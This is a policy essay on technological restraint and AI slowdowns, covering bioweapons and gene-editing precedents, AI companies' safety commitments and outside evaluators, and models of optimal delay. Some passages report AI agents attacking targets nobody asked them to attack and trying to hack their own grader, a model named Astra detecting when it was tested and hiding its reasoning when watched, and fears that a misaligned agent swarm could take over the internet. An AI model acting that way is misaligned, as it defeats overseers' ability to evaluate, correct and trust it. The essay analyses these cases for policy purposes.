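On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on what other countries did. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, and that developing them would mainly teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

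Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped that demand in 1971. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, in April 1972. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 parties, four states that have signed but not ratified, and five that have done neither.

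The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it almost from the start. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide a weapons programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

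Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons failed to reassure the Soviet Union, which changed its diplomacy but expanded its weapons programme. The people running that programme cannot have believed that American restraint was real, because they had no way to inspect American laboratories and judged them by their own.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons worked much better as a model for law. A ban would have been difficult to negotiate while the United States kept its own weapons, and most of the countries that joined the treaty have probably obeyed it. Imperiale and Casadevall note that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the treaty's first fifty years, and they credit the treaty with setting limits that have kept people safe. But many states had the same reasons as Nixon to think such weapons were not worth having, so the treaty deserves only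 part of the credit.

The United States could withstand cheating by others because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that abstained alone from a technology with no substitute would take a greater risk.

### Edited babies

In 2015 biologists again called for restraint, over the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Editing an embryo changes the DNA of the resulting child and of the child's descendants. *Trust in Science* points out that events closely followed those of the 1970s. A few scientists discussed the problem informally, published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. The conference, in Washington that December, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

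The restraint lasted about three years. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. He had needed only a small team. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but gave no public warning.

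He Jiankui's experiment shows that a norm can survive being broken. The scientists who condemned him included potential competitors, and nobody has openly followed his example. Of 106 countries surveyed in 2020, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none expressly permitted it. However, some of these laws are much older than CRISPR, so they can't all be the result of scientists holding back in 2015.

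Commercial interest has since grown. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year a new American company, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. The 1975 rules would have encouraged such research, but the funding also gives investors a financial interest in ending the norm.

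### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that predators might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create one, and that funders not fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

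The biologist Kate Adamala and some of her co-authors had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal. This makes their warning more credible, just as Boyer's and Cohen's signatures made the 1974 warning more credible. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to draw the line. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so Adamala and her co-authors did not want to ban them. Tools such as a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, are harder cases because they would help drug makers but would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

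The call not to create mirror bacteria has spread quickly from scientists to an international body, but most of those scientists have had to give up little. In 2024, "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and few laboratories were trying to make one. He Jiankui already had the means to edit heritable genomes when he broke the norm against it. The equivalent test for mirror bacteria will come when a laboratory is close to making one and has a reason to continue.

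### Technologies that nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for restraint in a much larger set of cases. States considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

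Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than they usually are, although he does not claim that restraint would be easy or wise for AI. He argues that much of the evidence is missing from history books, which cover weapons like the atomic bomb but rarely mention ones that nobody built. Even when historians know about an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked and overlook how moral concern or fear of accidents helped end it.

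It is also easy to read too much into examples of restraint. Maas includes projects that governments dropped because they cost too much or because officials were fighting one another, such as nuclear-powered aircraft. A list of abandoned technologies also can't show how common restraint is without a matching list of the dangerous technologies that people went on to build. And most of these cases are weak evidence about precedent, because a country can cancel a weapon it doesn't need without influencing anyone else.

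Grace makes a similar case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, with more examples from civilian life. She mentions that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people a year. In her view, people slow down technologies so often, and sometimes with so little justification, that slowing down AI is not a radical idea.

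Her colleagues later studied three valuable technologies that people held back from: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Society stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars or more from some of these, but it is unclear who would have received the money. A company that got a Covid vaccine approved a month earlier might have saved thousands of lives without selling many more doses. So these cases may show only that people forgo technologies that would mostly benefit others, whereas AI companies expect to keep much of the profit from AI.

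The history of geoengineering also shows that a single act can end restraint. Climate scientists had long treated research on it as taboo. In 2006 a leading climate journal published an essay by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen arguing that geoengineering deserved study, and within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

Maas lists features that made past restraint easier and that AI mostly lacks. Many abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses in the meantime, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI developers earn money from each model while they build the next, and several companies would have to agree to stop.

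### The race to the top

Amodei has built much of his case for Anthropic on precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making AI companies compete on safety. In his November essay, Amodei explains that this "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to push other companies to adopt them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He thinks Anthropic can in this way make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

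His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism is plausible, since the leading companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has a stake in the claim. A company can also become more interested in a practice without adopting it. Candidates can compare only what they can see, so a rival could win them back with a well-written policy or a larger safety team without changing its hidden conduct.

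Published safety frameworks are stronger evidence, because outsiders can date and compare them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the first of its kind, and the frameworks that rivals later adopted shared its unusual basic design. In September 2025, about two years after Anthropic voluntarily adopted its policy, California enacted a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

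The law also shows how a template can become outdated. Its rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic used fewer than that for most of its 2026 models. Many powerful new models may therefore fall outside rules that lawmakers wrote for the strongest models.

Some safety practices began at other companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's independent testing of unreleased models to GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's example also did not reach every developer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing before the release. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, but it evidently did not feel much pressure to publish them. It recruits mainly in China and gives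 its models away, so pressure from American job candidates and corporate customers has little effect on it.

### Embedded evaluators

A clearer test came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, without waiting for competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei said the team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

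Sam Altman wrote on the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Both companies were under unusual pressure, since Coxon had resigned four days earlier and the public was still learning about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might have announced some reform that month anyway. But Altman explicitly endorsed Amodei's plan within hours and promised the same specific measure, so Anthropic's example very probably shaped what he offered.

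What the two companies then did differed considerably.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, data and records selected for each investigation |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limits on which staff assessors may talk to |
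| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's promise | Initially six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Terms vary, and OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions |

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR has six employees inside Anthropic with company hardware and office space. If Anthropic redacts any of METR's findings, METR is allowed to question the redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval before it can publish. Reuters also learned that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication during negotiations because they feared leaks of trade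 secrets.

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks the arrangement falls far short of Altman's promise. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Both investigations are useful, but none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

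Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Nobody had a good answer when Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, asked colleagues why they were still haggling with auditors over small improvements when Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

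Anthropic's example led OpenAI to make a matching promise within hours and to keep part of it within two months. That is a real effect, since METR and the others can now examine OpenAI's unreleased models and training records. The partial follow-through also suggests that companies copy a promise more readily than the demanding parts of the practice. If OpenAI widens the access after these pilots, the precedent will look much stronger.

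### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came between Altman's promise and OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that other executives attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had indicated support for Amodei's call two weeks earlier.

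The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for fixing problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as suggesting that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

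The third layer extends outside evaluation to companies that had not promised it, such as Meta, so the accord is some evidence that the practice is spreading. But the accord requires less than Amodei asked for. It does not require evaluators to work inside the company or to have an employee's access. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast the companies develop AI.

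A weak common standard can undercut a stronger example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the assessors satisfy the accord but is troubled that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Before the accord, people could compare OpenAI only with what Altman and Amodei had said, but afterwards the company could cite a lower standard that the President had endorsed.

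### What governments made of it

Amodei also hoped to persuade governments to slow the whole industry. President Trump rejected the idea within days, calling it a "hoax" and insisting that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who suspected that the companies wanted rules that would handicap newer competitors. Sacks told them to slow down on their own if their models were frightening enough, and said they faced enormous legal liability if their products caused a damaging cyberattack. If he is right about liability, that could explain why several companies favoured caution at the same time without any of them following Anthropic's example.

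The Chinese government also responded critically. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had proposed cooperation with China, but in the same essay he asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Restraint is unlikely to reassure a rival when it comes with a plan to keep that rival behind. The Chinese response is therefore evidence against combining restraint with chip restrictions, but weaker evidence of how China would respond to an American slowdown without them.

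These were only first reactions. Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei notes with approval. A hotline wouldn't commit either country to slowing down, but it could help them trust each other's accounts of an accident. Anthropic can't claim much credit for the hotline, because the two governments had AI on the agenda for a planned summit before they reacted to the essay.

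### When the leader sets the wrong example

Anthropic's lead makes rivals more likely to follow its example, but it also speeds up the field, as Amodei concedes. Rivals can copy a leader's ambition as easily as its safety practices. Whether the company reduces the total risk depends on how much it improves rivals' safety practices and how much it speeds up their work.

As a made-up example, suppose that without Anthropic three other companies would be equally likely to build superintelligence first, each with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic joins as a fourth equal competitor with a risk of 12 per cent, and its example lowers the others' risk to 16. The total risk falls to 15 per cent:

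(¼ × 12) + (¾ × 16) = 15

Anthropic's own care accounts for two of the five points gained, and its example accounts for the other three. So precedent can matter more than what the company does with its own models. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than five points to each company's risk, the world would be safer without Anthropic. If only one of the three rivals follows the example, the gain falls to three points, and a smaller increase in risk from hurrying would cancel it.

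Nobody has measured these quantities. The copied frameworks and the evaluators show that the example has some effect, but not that it outweighs the acceleration. Amodei's evidence from recruits can't settle this either, because those recruits also help Anthropic build more powerful models, which its rivals then try to match.

Companies can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework for cases where competitors act recklessly, much like the one already in Anthropic's. The similarity is some evidence of influence, just as the earlier copying of frameworks is evidence for the race to the top. But two companies in the same competition might easily have thought of the same exception independently.

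Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise before it withdrew its pledge to pause. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. According to Obsolete, Anthropic had not fully done this when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. The company replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and had since defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. The change appeared in a marked-up document on its website but not in the main summary of revisions.

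A competitor watching this would learn that a company can loosen a safety promise that has become inconvenient and lose few customers. Evidence that the lesson has spread would be rivals weakening their own commitments soon after Anthropic does, especially if they cite its reasons. A law such as SB 53 limits the damage by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them rewrite those frameworks.

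## Whether extra time lowers the risk

Even if a slowdown bound every developer and people could end it whenever they chose, it would delay any good the technology can do, so its supporters have to show that waiting would make people safer.

Advocates of slowing down argue that protection takes time. Engineers have to build safeguards and discover how they fail, and testers may need months with a finished system. Passing a law can take years, and people can't debate a technology sensibly until they have some idea of what it does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society may need the option of taking more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

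The faster a technology advances, the less its overseers can do before the next version arrives. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, if a law takes two years to pass, the models will improve in that time about as much as they would have in four years at the old pace.

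### Work that cannot start sooner

A delay deserves credit only for work that people could not have done without it. Suppose a company plans to release a system three months after finishing it, but a thorough test takes nine months because testers have to watch how the system behaves over time. Hiring more testers would not shorten the test much, so the company needs a six-month delay to complete it. If the company also uses the delay to write a plan for shutting the system down in an emergency, the delay deserves no credit for the plan, because the company could have written it last year.

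People may also respond to a later deadline by starting later. If a laboratory always leaves its safety work until the last three months before a launch, it will still spend only three months on that work when the launch is postponed by a year.

Fist and Khan suggest in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that, with the right preparation, people might be able to manage the risks of automated AI research even if AI advances faster than it does today. They want the US government to start now on measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Doing more of this work in advance will leave less that requires a delay.

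### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to intervene. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre, but could hardly have foreseen smog and traffic jams. By 1960 those problems were plain, but many of the city's residents lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

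Amodei thinks 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause, was too early to slow AI because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He sees current models as an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

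Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. And in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

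Waiting for this knowledge also let the industry become entrenched. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so many more people now stand to lose money from a slowdown. But 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using today's AI systems if companies stopped building more powerful ones. Entrenchment is therefore a smaller obstacle to stopping the next model than to withdrawing current ones.

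Some people who wanted a pause in 2023 agree that a short one would have taught researchers little. They wanted it mainly because they thought it would make later pauses easier to arrange. But people who saw nothing useful come of the first pause might have refused a second.

A better reply to Amodei is that much of the necessary work did not require powerful models. Officials could have begun drafting laws, and engineers could have worked on ways to check what a foreign data centre was doing. In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* still said that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of development. But people could have built those tools between 2023 and 2026 without a pause, and mostly did not, so a pause alone might not have produced them.

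Amodei's test for when to slow down also leaves little room for error, because the same abilities make a model both worth studying and dangerous. Researchers can learn a lot about deception from a model that is able to deceive them, but they need to be ready to stop by the time such a model exists. That is a reason to prepare for a slowdown before models are capable enough to make one useful.

The Internet Governance Project drew a different lesson in June 2026, a month before the break-in, noting that three years after the open letter humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. This is some evidence against predictions of disaster within three years, but hardly any against a more moderate worry. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent a year would have seen a 94 per cent chance of getting through three years safely.

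### When waiting stops paying

A delay leaves people exposed to background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the technology. These causes include nuclear war and engineered pandemics for a civilization, and cancer and old age for one person. If the technology would eventually protect people from these dangers, they should not wait for it to become perfectly safe.

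Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, derives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let P be the chance that launching the technology now would cause a catastrophe. Suppose that research reduces P at a proportional rate of k a year, and that the background risk is h a year. The chance of getting through both dangers after a delay of t years is

e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

Waiting longer reduces the technology's risk by kP a year. It also adds background risk, but this makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost is h(1 − P) a year. Waiting pays until the two are equal:

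kP = h(1 − P), which gives P = h/(k + h)

If the technology's risk starts at P₀, it falls to this level after

t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(k + h)/h] years

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and k is 0.2, so the risk halves about every three and a half years. The table gives the best delay for three levels of background risk and the chance of success for several delays.

| Background risk a year | Launch when the technology's risk reaches | Best delay | Success if launched now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After the best delay |
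|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18 years | 80% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.75% | 3.6% | 8.6 years | 80% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 2.5% | 11% | 2.9 years | 80% | 82% | 76% | 83% |

The best delay varies sixfold across the rows, but in all of them a five-year delay is better than none. In the bottom row, any delay of less than about seven years is better than launching immediately. People who disagree about background risk could therefore agree on the first few years of a slowdown and argue later about how long to continue it.

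### Present people and future people

The three values of h come from different views about whose survival matters. Carlsmith suggests 0.1 per cent a year for civilization as a whole, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over a century without AI. For individuals he suggests 0.75 per cent, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and converts this into a constant yearly risk of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

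Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live should use a figure like the first. A person who dies during a delay loses the chance of a much longer life, but only a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilization takes away humanity's future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they reduced the risk of such a catastrophe. In his 2026 paper, he deliberately considers only people who already exist, for whom an ordinary death is as final as extinction.

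Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future people would be a glaring moral omission. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years and perhaps much longer. Even people who reject any duty to future generations may want to use a lower yearly risk of death than Bostrom's constant 2.5 per cent. That rate implies 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The risk for people now alive will rise as they age, so 2.5 per cent may be a fair average over their lifetimes, but it is much too high for the next few years. With a rate closer to the actual death rate, the best delay in the example is nearer to eight years than three.

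People alive today also differ in their interests. In the example, a patient with a one in ten chance of dying each year would not want to wait at all, because her threshold for launching is 33 per cent. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

The background risk may not stay constant either. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that other dangers could grow during it, for instance if existing AI systems help more people make biological weapons. If the risk to civilization rose to 1 per cent a year, the best delay in the example would fall from 18 years to about 7. But safe superintelligence might not remove every other danger. If it only halved a background risk of 0.1 per cent, waiting would add less risk, and the best delay would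 rise to about 22 years.

Carlsmith also warns against prolonging a slowdown until there is something like a formal proof of safety. Suppose 5 of the original 20 percentage points come from dangers that research can't reduce. A government that insisted on a total risk below 1 per cent would then wait forever while background risk kept accumulating. In the middle row of the table, people would do better to launch after about 7.4 years, with a remaining risk of about 8 per cent.

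Even if a slowdown binds everyone, somebody has to decide when it ends, and Binder points out that governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose k is 0.1. Humanity should launch when the risk falls to about 1 per cent, but a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at 9 per cent. A safety technique that reduced the risk from 12 to 8 per cent could make things worse, because that government would launch immediately instead of waiting.

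### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who postpones the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery, but his disease may kill him while he waits. Likewise, everyone now alive will eventually die if nobody builds superintelligence, and Bostrom expects a safe one to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He first compares launching now with never launching. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would fall to 33 per cent.

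Next he asks how long to wait if safety improves. His formula differs slightly from Binder's because it counts the years people live during the delay. With the values in the bottom row of the table, it gives a best delay of 3.1 years instead of 2.9.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many other combinations of starting risk and safety progress. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months when the risk falls by a tenth each year and 2.6 years when it falls by half each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years. The delays are longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress soon brings most of the benefit and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting.

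In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch at once even with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, if that risk will never fall. A 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, which is more than the 40 people could otherwise expect. Hardly anyone would take this gamble, and the result reverses if future years of life are discounted at 3 per cent a year. It is then best never to launch, even at a risk of 50 per cent, if safety cannot improve. Discounting changes the results much less when the risk is moderate and safety improves at a reasonable rate.

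Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can examine the system itself and use it in their work. Suppose people will tolerate only two years of delay. If k, the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk, is 0.1 during early development, delaying then lowers a 20 per cent risk to about 16 per cent. If k is 0.7 once the system exists, delaying at that stage lowers the same risk to about 5 per cent.

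This advice assumes that the finished system is safe to keep in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents tried to hack their own grader, which suggests otherwise. If a system can do serious damage during testing, developers have to pause before they finish building it, when, according to Bostrom, there is less to learn.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom considers only how long and how well people alive today would live, although many of them also care about future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

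Bostrom answered similar criticism when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong. He said he was not arguing that concern for existing people is the correct standard, or the one he would endorse overall, but studying it as one part of a more complicated view. This is a legitimate way to do philosophy, but it means the delays in the paper are not policy recommendations. His surgery analogy is also weakest on consent, since patients choose operations for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence would affect everyone. Still, people dying now have not consented to a delay either, so asking the majority does not remove the conflict between them and the young.

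### What a delay costs

Amodei has personal reasons to take seriously the harm delay could cause. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years earlier. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Bostrom grants that new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. Delaying AI would still cause just as many deaths, because every stage of the treatments' introduction would begin later. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year. Each year of delay would then lead to about 20 million additional deaths, even if the treatments took decades to spread.

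Slowing AI development does less harm if people can get many of the benefits of more advanced AI from systems that already exist. According to 80,000 Hours, today's models could still transform science and medicine, and people have barely begun to use them. An estimate of the lives lost to a slowdown should therefore include only those that more advanced systems would save and existing ones would not. Nobody knows how many that is, and the people who expect the most from superintelligence think the number is large.

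Even if the technology would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, delaying it could save more lives than it lost. In the example, the first year of waiting reduces the risk from 20 to 16.4 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, this saves 290 million lives on average. The saving shrinks every year, and after eight or nine years it no longer exceeds the 62 million deaths in each year of waiting. Benefits to people now alive can therefore be enough to justify delay, provided the risk is that high and falls that fast.

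### Whether safety improves with time

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, even a short delay is worthwhile only if k is more than four times the background risk. That threshold is 0.4 per cent a year for civilization, but for individuals it is 3 per cent by Carlsmith's figure and 10 per cent by Bostrom's. Carlsmith thinks the improvement needed would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years. Bostrom also assumes that safety improves with time, but neither measures how fast, and there is no established way to measure it.

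The people closest to the problem disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years. Both views could fit the same rate of progress. If the risk started at 20 per cent and halved every 18 months, it would take about six and a half years to reach 1 per cent. But Amodei also expects good choices to make the risk very small, apparently without such a long delay. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution can achieve that.

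In 2026 OpenAI showed how a company can waste the time it gains. It paused its biggest training run to improve security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Astra's own training was paused for a little more than two weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it without waiting any longer.

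Astra's behaviour also makes it harder to know whether safety is improving. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model fails every test except those it recognises. If a dangerous model would recognise half the tests, passing one reduces the chance that this model is dangerous to 11 per cent. If it would recognise all of them, the chance stays at 20 per cent, however many tests the model passes. In that second case, a laboratory could report steady progress for years while k was zero.

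Some opponents of a pause expect safety research to stall if researchers have no new models to study, and think that theoretical work done before capable models existed misled the field. This is a serious objection to a complete halt lasting decades, but it is less convincing for a delay of a few years, because researchers have not come close to understanding the models they already have. Carlsmith wants developers to slow down in stages instead, with safety research continuing throughout and each new level of capability requiring its own evidence of safety. Researchers would then get new models to study, though more slowly.

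How fast safety improves may also depend on how much of the research AI can do. Davidson tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now because AI could by then help much more with the problems a pause is meant to solve. But he supports efforts to make a pause possible, since one may well be needed by then. His preference for waiting depends on people being able to trust the AI doing the research, which is one of the problems they would be trying to solve.

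The evidence that people can use a pause well is better outside AI. Biologists used the recombinant DNA moratorium to agree on containment rules, though nobody knows how much those rules reduced the danger.

AI researchers could get a more direct estimate by taking a model from two years ago and comparing how often it misbehaves under the best safeguards of that time and under today's. Because the model would be the same, any improvement would come from better safety work. The researchers would need tests that the model could not recognise. The result would apply only to models of that ability, since safeguards that work on an old model might fail on a much more capable one.

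## How a partial slowdown can raise the risk

If only careful developers wait, they gain time to make their own technology safer, but a careless developer becomes more likely to finish first. A delay that would protect people if everyone took part can then put them in more danger.

### The theory of the second best

The example of the two pills showed that when one part of an ideal is out of reach, the other parts may no longer be worth having. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this result, called the theorem of the second best, for a whole economy in 1956. Turnovsky explains in *Theory of Second Best* that we cannot tell from the theorem alone how far, or in which direction, the best achievable policy departs from the ideal.

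Suppose a country taxes tea at 10 per cent and coffee at 5 per cent. People would be best off if it taxed neither, but the government cannot repeal the tea tax. If it repeals the coffee tax, the country looks more like the ideal, but more people who prefer tea will buy coffee to avoid the tea tax. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculates the effect in a simple economy with three goods. If one good carries a permanent tax of 10 per cent, the best tax on the second is 4.6 per cent, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 9.6 per cent leaves people worse off. If the permanent tax is 100 per cent, abolishing a tax of up to 61 per cent also leaves them worse off.

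Restraint can work in a similar way. People might be safest if every developer waited 18 years. But if careless developers will not wait at all, 18 years may be the wrong delay for the careful ones.

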